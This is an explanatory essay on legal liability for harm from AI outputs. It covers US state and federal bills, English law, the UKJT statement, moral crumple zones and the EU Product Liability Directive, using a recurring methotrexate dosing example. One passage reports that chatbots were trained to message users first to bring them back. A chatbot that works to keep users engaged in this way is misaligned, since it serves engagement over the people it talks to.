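The Utah Legislature adopted a narrower rule in 2024, now in chapter 13-77 of the state code, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A business that breaks a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement, carried out the act or helped with the violation. The rule covers only the statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces. In 2026 the legislature also passed *S.B. 256*, under which it is no defence to libel or slander that generative AI created the communication.

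The chapter also requires some users to disclose their use of AI. For example, licensed professionals must prominently disclose when a client is receiving medical or legal advice from generative AI, and they must follow all the rules of their occupation when they provide services through it. A business that clearly labels its chatbot as AI is protected from enforcement for failing to disclose it, but the label does not excuse false statements by the chatbot.

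Utah's rule mostly affects businesses that offer customers a chatbot. These businesses can usually test the chatbot before launch, so it matters less that they cannot check every answer it gives. But a small shop that rents a chatbot from a supplier may be little better at testing it than its customers are.

The state can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of the chapter. A court can also make the business give up money it received through the violation and have that money paid to the people it injured. If a customer paid $40 for a supplement because a chatbot wrongly said it was safe to take with methotrexate, the customer might get the $40 back this way, but would probably have to bring a separate claim for a hospital bill. The chapter does not prevent such claims or make them easier.

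### Assigning the harm to the owner or user

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would make any direct or indirect harm from an AI system's output "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they used the system as intended or misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not merely because someone misused the system.

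State representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025. It also declares that AI systems are not sentient and bars them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. Claggett wants courts to hold a human responsible instead of "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He also said the bill would not make companies responsible for the misuse of software that works correctly. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because it would stop a corporation from deploying an AI agent and then denying responsibility for what the agent did.

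The main clause does not mention carelessness. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators, Strohacker (2025) interprets the clause as holding users liable for the harm an AI system causes. If courts agree, it would be a form of strict liability, and the care assistant would be responsible for the wrong dose even if no care assistant could have recognised it as wrong. This is the plainest form of the user-responsibility rule, and it would apply to people without a professional's training or insurance.

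Under the bill, an injured care home resident would not need to prove that anyone was careless, whereas a resident in California would. The resident would probably sue the care home, because it has more money than its staff and the bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. But the bill doesn't define a user or explain how an owner and a user should divide the cost.

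The last omission matters most for patients who ask an AI system for advice at home. The patient is both the user and the injured person, so the bill appears to make patients responsible for their own injuries unless they can prove a defect in the model. A patient who could not recognise a wrong dose is unlikely to be able to prove this.

Even proof of a defect might not make a developer liable. TechNet told legislators that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design and that the bill's liability provisions posed an "existential risk" to developers. But Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, said that product liability generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If Scott is right, the bill could place responsibility for the harm firmly on users while claims against developers had little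 effect, because those claims must be consistent with product liability principles. Scott warned that extending product liability to software would be a heavy burden for companies and possibly a prohibitive one for open-source developers, whom he wanted to exempt.

TechNet and Scott also thought the bill defined AI too broadly. Scott read it as covering spellcheck and satellite navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the definition. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. The bill will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their session ends on 31 December 2026.

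A Missouri bill, SB 1012, had almost the same clause on owners and users but also declared AI systems to be products. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) opposed it on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Bos called the product clause fatal to the bill because it would make companies liable for behaviour that emerges unpredictably from complex systems. Bos does not mention that the same unpredictability is a good reason not to hold users liable, who know less about the system than its developer does. According to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), the bill failed, and the only AI measure to pass in that year's session was a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy or a mental health diagnosis.

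### Shielding the developer when a professional uses the tool

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. The RISE Act would give a developer immunity from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional has specialist training and a licence or certificate, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgement when using tools.

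To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product. The *model card* covers matters such as the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed and what it should not be used for. The *model specification* contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones it receives before a user types anything. The developer could black out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.

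Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the product fails. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm caused by the delay.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, says that present rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between state laws discourage investment. Under the bill, professionals would remain responsible for checking outputs and for the advice they give. In return, they would get information that many developers now keep to themselves. According to the bill's findings, a lack of transparency makes it difficult for professionals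 to judge when a tool is suitable.

This diagnosis is sensible, but disclosure helps professionals choose a tool much more than it helps them evaluate an output. If a model card shows that a tool often confuses weekly and daily doses, a hospital can decide not to use it for prescriptions. But an error rate on the card, like the surveyors' random samples, does not show a doctor which answers are wrong.

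The bill defines an error partly as an output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". A developer could therefore be careless about a foreseeable error and still be immune, as long as it was not reckless and kept its documents up to date.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its product mixes up weekly and daily doses. On 20 March a doctor who has no reason to doubt the product relies on its mistaken output, and the patient falls ill. The developer still has 11 days to update its documents, so it keeps its immunity unless its silence was reckless. A negligence claim against the doctor also fails because the doctor was not careless, so the patient bears the loss unless the hospital is liable.

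If the same patient had got the same answer at home, the immunity would not apply, because no professional was involved, and the patient could sue the developer under state law. Asking a doctor would therefore take away the patient's claim against the developer. The bill makes sense only if doctors usually catch the errors, and its definition of a learned professional assumes that they exercise independent judgement when they use the tool. A patient's lawyer might argue that a doctor who copied the answer without thinking was not a learned professional, so the developer had no immunity.

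The bill was written to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still at the committee stage.

### How English law would treat the same harm

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on 7 July 2026 on harm from AI. It covers the private law of England and Wales on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*). The guidance matters because very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

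The UKJT concludes that existing law can deal with most of these harms. Contracts will usually settle who pays among the companies that supply and use an AI system. Otherwise the injured person will mainly rely on negligence. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, summarises how negligence would apply in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model on which others build applications, is mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee.

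The distinction between developers depends on what each can anticipate. A company that sells a tool for calculating drug doses knows what its customers will ask and what happens if the answer is wrong. The company behind the underlying model may not know that the tool exists. But that company should expect people to ask a popular chatbot about their medication, so the general rule may protect it less in the methotrexate case than the summary suggests.

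The statement focuses on users partly because they decide whether to use AI. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the harm comes from the use of AI, or sometimes from the decision not to use it. That reason applies more to a hospital that buys a system than to a nurse who has to use it.

Strict liability would rarely help the injured person. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers, but only for defective "goods". According to the UKJT, an AI system that is purely software probably does not qualify, although a robot containing AI would. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act, including its treatment of software.

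An English court would not assume that the user could evaluate the output. But if a reasonable user would have relied on it, the injured person must find someone else who was careless. The UKJT suggests that courts could relax the rules on causation when several parties each breached a duty and together caused the harm. This could help a patient whose doctor and software supplier were both careless, but it would not help a patient who cannot show that anyone was careless. That patient would usually have to rely on an exception, such as a hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients.

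### Professionals who do not use AI

Under the UKJT's analysis, professionals can be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, fail to investigate it properly or do not test its outputs effectively. They can also be negligent for not using AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. For example, if competent radiologists ran every head scan through a tool that detects bleeding, a radiologist who skipped it and missed a bleed might be liable.

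This weakens the reply that people who cannot judge an output are free not to use it. The radiologist may be at fault for working without the tool, even if they cannot explain why it flagged one scan and not another. The rule can still be fair if trials show that the tool finds more bleeds than radiologists working alone. The radiologist would then be responsible for following good practice, but would not have to guarantee each result.

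Courts judge good practice by what competent members of the profession do, using expert witnesses and professional guidance. Regulators' guidance can therefore affect compensation as well as discipline. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that the surveyors' standard on AI will influence how courts judge surveyors. A surveyor who never recorded why an output was reliable could face discipline by RICS and find a negligence claim harder to defend. A strict rule that professionals must verify everything could expose them to the same two risks, even where thorough verification is impractical.

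### When the injured person is the user

The UKJT added a section on contributory negligence to its final statement. In its example, a driver asks an AI system to plan a route and suffers harm by following it. If the driver knew that the route had serious hazards and that another route avoided them, a court would probably reduce the damages. If the full loss was £100,000 and the court put the driver's share of the blame at 30%, the driver would receive £70,000.

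The example is easy because the driver already had the information needed to reject the advice. A long-term methotrexate patient with a labelled box would be in much the same position if they followed a chatbot's advice to take the drug daily, but a new patient with no label would not.

According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT also mentions users who ignore an AI system's instructions and warnings, or who fail to intervene when errors first emerge. These cases are harder to judge. A patient can follow a warning not to use the tool for drug doses, but a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the patient identify which answers are wrong, and few people would check everything because of it. If courts treated both warnings alike, developers could reduce their liability by adding a general disclaimer.

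The UKJT thinks the argument for reducing damages is stronger when the injured person was using AI commercially. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* identifies the type of user and how far they verified the output as key themes. This allows courts to expect less from a patient than from a business. Contributory negligence can reduce the damages but cannot remove the defendant's liability. But the patient must first establish that someone else is liable, and a patient who took a general chatbot's advice at home may have no one to sue except its developer.

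## The case for holding the institution responsible

The hospital doctor who copied the daily dose of methotrexate did not choose the AI assistant, and the hospital may have allowed only a few minutes for each prescription. Critics of the user-responsibility rule argue that the organisation should be held responsible for such failures, because it selects the tool, sets the workload and decides who checks the outputs.

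### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the image to people who work with automated systems. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed those readings, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

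The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. Elish objects that the law and the public still held the pilot responsible for everything, even though automation and its designers had taken over much of the control.

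Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, so the case is better evidence that others also deserved blame than that the pilots deserved none. Her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, is closer to an AI output that nobody can check. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the machine to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The technicians could not have known, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault.

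A doctor who relies on a wrong sepsis score is in much the same position as those technicians. But if nobody investigates the software, the patient's file will show only that the doctor made the decision.

### Making institutions justify the tool first

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that promising human oversight can itself do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on such oversight. These policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that they cannot. The promise still reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool and later blame its staff.

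Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, as Green acknowledges, but they had not chosen to give detectives this software.

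Green also sees a contradiction in how agencies use these tools. They often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

He proposes two stages that an agency should complete before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. In the first, the agency publishes a written justification, which must show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that staff can oversee it as planned. To show that staff can oversee it, the agency must run experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring once the tool is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process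 for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval.

A hospital could adapt the first stage for its sepsis score by testing the score on its own past patients, then comparing the decisions of doctors who see the score with those of doctors who don't. If the doctors followed wrong scores as readily as right ones, the hospital could not count their review as a safeguard. The second stage is harder to adapt because a private clinic has no council to approve its software.

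Under Green's proposal, humans would make decisions alone until evidence supports using a tool. That is a sensible default when an algorithm helps decide who goes to prison, but it is less obviously right for an alarm that warns of dangerous doses, because patients would go without a second check while the alarm was being tested.

Green would hold front-line staff less accountable if the tool was unfit for use or if nobody could reasonably expect them to oversee it, but he does not want to excuse them altogether.

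### What clinicians told to use AI may face

Helen Smith and Jonathan Ives of the University of Bristol conclude in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors* (2026) that a clinician who follows a wrong output could be held legally responsible, even under criminal law, because the clinician chose to follow the recommendation. They argue that this could be unfair, since the developer built the system to influence clinical decisions and the employer may have told the clinician to use it.

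The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. It commissioned a workshop on AI from the Bristol team in February 2026. The PSA's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four candidates for responsibility: the professional, the employer, the developer and the professional's regulator. The workshop's 38 participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. Professionals who use AI, whose liability was under discussion, had separate events.

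Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that participants feared pressure from employers. A hospital might use the time AI saves to book more patients, leaving staff too little time to check the outputs. One group suggested that regulators write guidance that professionals could show their employers when they need more time. The suggestion is modest but useful, because managers are more likely to act on a regulator's guidance than on an individual's complaint.

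Participants also discussed a dental practice whose AI tool could not understand every accent. They placed most of the responsibility on the developer and some on the practice, which should have checked the tool properly before using it. But according to one comment, a regulator probably could not pursue the developer and would focus on the practice or the dentist instead. The professional can end up as the main target because the regulator has no power over anyone else.

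One of the workshop's key findings is that professionals should not bear sole responsibility for risks that arise from the wider system. One group distinguished responsibility from punishment. In its view, a professional who had no time to check a record might still be responsible for it without deserving a sanction. A regulator could adopt that distinction without a change in the law.

### How the law can hold an institution liable

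English law has three main ways to make a hospital pay for harm to a patient. The most familiar is *vicarious liability*, under which employers pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness at work. The patient must still prove that an employee was careless, so this route covers the overlooked methotrexate dose but not a hidden error in the sepsis score. The hospital also cannot be vicariously liable for the AI system, because the system is not a legal person.

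A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. It might buy an unsuitable tool, ignore reports of errors or give doctors too many cases to check. Holding the hospital liable for these failures fits the critics' argument best, because it controlled those decisions. However, the patient needs evidence about how the hospital chose and tested the tool, and the hospital holds most of that evidence.

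The third route is a non-delegable duty. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* in 2013, after a pupil suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractors' carelessness even if it had chosen them carefully. The duty applies when a vulnerable person, such as a hospital patient, is in an organisation's care, has no control over how the organisation carries out its task, and is harmed because a contractor was careless in doing part of that task.

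Suppose a hospital sends scans to an outside company whose AI system reports on them, and the company carelessly releases a faulty update. A patient whose tumour was missed could use this duty to claim against the hospital without showing that the doctor or the hospital's managers did anything wrong. The hospital would then have to pursue the company.

But the duty does not guarantee error-free treatment. The hospital is liable only if someone to whom it delegated the work was careless, and an AI system cannot be careless in the legal sense. Courts have also not settled when using software counts as delegation. A service that returns a finished diagnosis looks like a contractor doing the hospital's work, whereas an assistant that looks up doses looks more like equipment. Courts could extend the duty by asking whether the AI system's work fell below the standard of a competent human. The hospital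 would then be liable for the wrong sepsis score even if everyone had been careful, but this would change the law considerably.

### How far the self-driving car is a model

Parliament has already decided that one kind of user should not be held responsible for what an automated system does. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of *user-in-charge*, a person who is in a position to control the car while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. If the car runs a red light by itself, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence. The protection has exceptions, such as when the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. The section that defines the role did not come into force when the Act was passed.

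This immunity covers criminal offences, not claims for compensation. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, insurers compensate the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer that applied for authorisation.

That entity is closer to a developer than to a hospital. The Act's rules for vehicles that travel without a user-in-charge offer a better parallel to the hospital. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a licensed operator must oversee such a vehicle in addition to the self-driving entity. The passenger does not have to supervise the driving, and two named organisations are responsible for it.

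Much of this depends on operating limits and a safety standard that AI advice lacks. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the authorisation for each self-driving feature must specify where and in what circumstances it may operate. Authorised vehicles must also be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A general chatbot will answer questions about methotrexate, pensions and tax in the same conversation, and nobody has tested it against a competent adviser in each field.

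The car also takes over the driving at a clear moment, whereas an AI assistant that recommends a dose never takes over the prescribing, because the doctor still has to decide whether to use the answer. A law that protected everyone who followed advice would also protect the doctor who ignored a contradictory medication chart.

The comparison works better for a narrow tool whose outputs nobody is expected to review one by one. A hospital could restrict the sepsis score to adults on certain wards, test it against doctors' own predictions and name the department responsible for it. Doctors on those wards would still be responsible for ignoring a patient who was visibly getting worse, but not for a hidden error in the score.

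### Replacing individual sign-off in Utah

In *To err is human*, Raj Rattan questions whether a clinician's signature should remain the main safeguard. Rattan is the dental director of Medical Protection, which supports clinicians facing complaints and claims. He considers human oversight essential for now, but warns that tired and overloaded clinicians may become the weak link as AI improves. The question would then be how to redesign the oversight.

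Utah is testing one such redesign. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the system chooses from a short list of treatments for the skin, and oversight by physicians loosens in three stages:

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
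- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- **After that:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician's review can protect the patient whose prescription is being checked. In later stages, it mainly protects future patients, because it can reveal a pattern of errors and lead the company to correct or stop the system. In the final stage, most patients will receive a prescription that no physician ever reviews.

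Utah has made the company Nolla answerable for its AI service in exchange for relaxing certain rules for 12 months. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and it must submit those terms to the state for review before launch. This is the opposite of a contract that makes customers solely responsible for the outputs they use.

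Because Nolla provides both the AI and the medical service, it can't blame a separate hospital for choosing a bad tool. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their ordinary legal claims, except any that depend on the relaxed rules. But the agreement doesn't guarantee them compensation, so a patient with a badly burned face may still have to prove negligence or a defect.

The first 500 cases might not include a rare error. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 61% chance that none of those patients received one. That may be a reasonable risk for acne creams, especially as sampling continues, but not for methotrexate, where one such error can kill.

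An earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic lets AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. It excludes new diagnoses and drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring (Medical Economics, 2026), so methotrexate would not qualify. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). DevStyleR reports that the AI must agree with the physicians in more than 98% of the first group and 99% of the second.

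A 99% agreement rate still means ten disagreements in 1,000 cases, which matter far more if they involve dangerous drugs than if they involve trivial details. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate.

DevStyleR adds that the prescriptions still carry a licensed physician's name. After the first 250 cases, that physician may not have seen the prescription before it reached the pharmacy. If regulators treated the name as proof of personal responsibility, they would create a moral crumple zone in a programme meant to make individual sign-off unnecessary.

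### When the institution cannot evaluate the tool either

Institutions often lack information too, including audit firms that follow the FRC's process for certifying tools. Testing the outputs can supply some of it, but finding rare errors takes a great many tests. Suppose a medical practice issues 200 prescriptions a month with the help of AI, and one in 10,000 contains a serious error. The practice would see such an error about once every four years, so it would learn almost nothing about the tool from its own records.

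Moving responsibility from the user to the institution does not help a family doctor who practices alone, because the doctor is both. In the PSA workshop, one participant said that practitioners who work alone often expect their regulator to take the place of management. But the regulator does not always have the expertise to advise them on AI and may have to send them elsewhere.

Small practices could share the work. Participants suggested that regional health bodies or groups of practices appoint an AI officer to help with safety policies, training and complaints. The officer could also combine error reports from 100 practices like the one above, which together would see about two serious errors a month. Each practice would still be responsible for following the officer's advice, but expecting each one to repeat the tests would be unfair.

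Sharing responsibility creates a different problem. So many people contribute to a complex system that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls this the "problem of many hands". The workshop's participants ran into it. They widely supported shared responsibility, but Smith and colleagues report that the discussion produced no clear way to decide who should be responsible for what.

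English law has a partial solution for compensation. If several careless parties cause the same injury, the patient can usually recover the full amount from any one of them, who can then claim contributions from the others. Professional discipline has no equivalent, so institutions need to assign the work in advance. A hospital can record who tested the tool, who set the number of cases per shift and who must act on reports of errors. EU law will require part of this by making deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to competent people.

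None of this helps a patient if everyone did their job properly and the sepsis score was still wrong. To cover that case, the law could make hospitals strictly liable for harm from the AI tools they choose. Hospitals benefit from the tools and can insure against the cost more easily than patients can. But the same rule would make a one-person practice insure against faults it could not find. The practice could stop using a faulty tool, but usually only the developer could correct the model.

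## The case for a developer duty of care

The developer of an AI assistant could ask it about methotrexate 15,000 times before any patient does. If one answer in 5,000 wrongly gave a daily dose, a test of that size would have about a 95% chance of revealing the error. A patient who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is wrong. Supporters of a developer duty of care argue that a company able to test at this scale should be legally required to do so.

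### What the duty would require

What counts as reasonable care depends on the product. Before releasing an assistant that answers medical questions, a developer would have to work out which wrong answers could injure people and test for them, including with questions worded the way worried or poorly informed people would ask them. If the tests went badly, the developer would have to change the design, for example by making the assistant look up every dose in an approved list of medicines. The developer would also have to warn users about dangers it could not remove.

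After release, the developer would have to keep testing the assistant, because an update can introduce new errors. It would also have to look for patterns in the assistant's mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people ask about methotrexate in a month. If one answer in 5,000 gives a dangerous dose, about 20 people receive such an answer, and each sees only their own conversation. The developer may have records of all 20, although privacy settings can limit what it keeps and reads.

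After a report of harm, the developer would have to investigate, correct the fault and warn people who might have received the same answer. If the correction took time, the developer might have to stop the assistant from answering questions about doses until it was done. Correcting a model that runs on the developer's own servers protects every user at once, whereas a hospital that retrains its doctors protects only its own patients.

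Strict product liability does not depend on the developer's conduct. If the developer ran all 15,000 tests and missed the error by bad luck, it has probably met its duty of care, so a negligence claim would fail. The patient could still win under strict liability by proving that the assistant was defective. But strict liability applies only after someone is hurt, while a statute can let a regulator enforce a duty of care before then.

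### The advocates' argument

*It's Time for Accountability*, published by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on 30 November 2026, argues for a duty of care to children who use chatbots. The group wants Congress to make developers and deployers take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and operating chatbots. Companies would have to evaluate their products for child safety and publish the results.

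No federal law specifically requires such testing, although 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. The group doubts that voluntary promises are enough, since large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also profit when users stay longer. Leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to bring them back.

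The best evidence from Americans for Responsible Innovation is an October test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks a compulsory risk assessment could have led OpenAI to catch this problem, which is plausible because an outside nonprofit with far less access found it. Children in crisis are also among the users least able to judge what a chatbot says, so making them responsible for its output does not protect anyone.

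The argument about testing and design applies to adults too. A developer can find an error that recurs across thousands of conversations, but it usually lacks a doctor's knowledge of the individual patient. Its duty would therefore add to the doctor's duty without replacing it.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to extend strict liability to software across its member states. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must adopt the necessary laws by 9 December. Directives normally work through national legislation, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's older law. The older rules also continue to apply to products already on the market, unless someone later modifies those products substantially.

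The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, state that AI developers should count as manufacturers. A hospital that builds its own sepsis score could also be a manufacturer, since the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

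A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, which under the recitals includes predictable mistakes by children and by people who lose concentration. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes would not protect the developer. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if nobody expected it.

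The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

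The law firm Freshfields calls the rule on complexity "remarkably claimant-friendly" and warns that courts may often use it to avoid examining the evidence properly. That could be unfair to a developer with good test results. But without the rule, a patient might have to explain why a model wrote "day" instead of "week", which even the developer may be unable to do.

The recitals leave one large uncertainty for people who rely on AI advice, because they treat software as a product but not information. The directive therefore does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held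 that the newspaper was not a defective product.

A developer could argue that "once a day" is wrong information of the same kind. The patient could reply that a newspaper only prints its author's words, whereas the assistant is software that generated the answer itself. The patient has the better argument, because the assistant's purpose is to answer questions. But if courts disagree, the directive will do little for people injured by bad advice.

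### What the methotrexate patient would have to prove

Suppose a patient in the EU asks a newly released assistant about a first prescription of methotrexate. The patient takes ten milligrams a day for a week and goes to hospital with bone marrow failure. Assuming that the directive covers the answer, the patient's two possible claims against the developer compare as follows:

| | Ordinary negligence | Revised Product Liability Directive |
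|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | The developer owed the patient a duty and did not take reasonable care | No proof needed |
| **Defect** | Not a separate requirement, but the patient must show what the developer should have found or prevented | The assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, though the court may presume this |
| **Causation** | Reasonable care would have prevented the injury | The defect caused the injury, which the court presumes if the injury is typical of the defect |
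| **Loss** | Injury or another loss that national law recognises | Death, injury, or damage to private property or data |

The patient could produce the saved conversation, the hospital records and the official dosing instructions. These should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. Causation should also be fairly easy to establish, because bone marrow damage is a typical result of taking methotrexate every day.

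Proving the defect is harder. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. That bottle is defective even if the factory's other million bottles are sound. A court could treat a single dangerous answer the same way, or it could judge the assistant as a whole. The developer could then argue that an assistant that gives one wrong answer in 5,000 is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and the case would depend on what error rate is acceptable, much like a negligence claim. Judging the single answer seems right when it recommends a potentially fatal dose. Applying that test to every harmful answer, though, would make developers pay for almost any injury from bad advice.

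The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence would rarely excuse an error that repeated questioning could reveal. The court may reduce or refuse the award if the patient was at fault, for example by ignoring a box marked "once a week".

If a careless doctor had copied the dose instead, the patient could still claim the full amount from the developer, which might then seek a contribution from the doctor. The proposed RISE Act in the United States could make the developer immune in that case. The directive also prevents companies from limiting an injured person's claim by contract.

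However, it does not cover purely financial loss. A client who loses part of a pension because of a badly drafted clause would need another kind of claim, usually in contract or negligence. The European Commission proposed the *EU AI Liability Directive* to help people bring negligence claims over AI. The proposal dealt only with the burden of proof in claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI system's output. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025 and has no replacement planned.

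### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in September 2025. The bill combines a duty of care with strict liability. A developer would be liable for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, and breaking an express promise about the product. Even a careful developer would be liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

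A person who claims the design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The methotrexate patient could point to an assistant that looks up doses in an approved list. The patient would not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

A developer's duty to warn depends partly on what users can evaluate. A developer need not warn about an open and obvious risk, but the court must consider what an ordinary user knows and presume that the risk was not obvious to anyone under 18. An ordinary adult probably knows that chatbots make mistakes but not that taking methotrexate daily can kill. The outcome might therefore depend on whether the court treated the risk as chatbot error in general or as the danger of daily methotrexate.

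Under the bill, a hospital that used the assistant as intended would normally be dismissed from a claim if the developer was in court and able to pay. The hospital would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the assistant or deliberately misused it. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive an injured person's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

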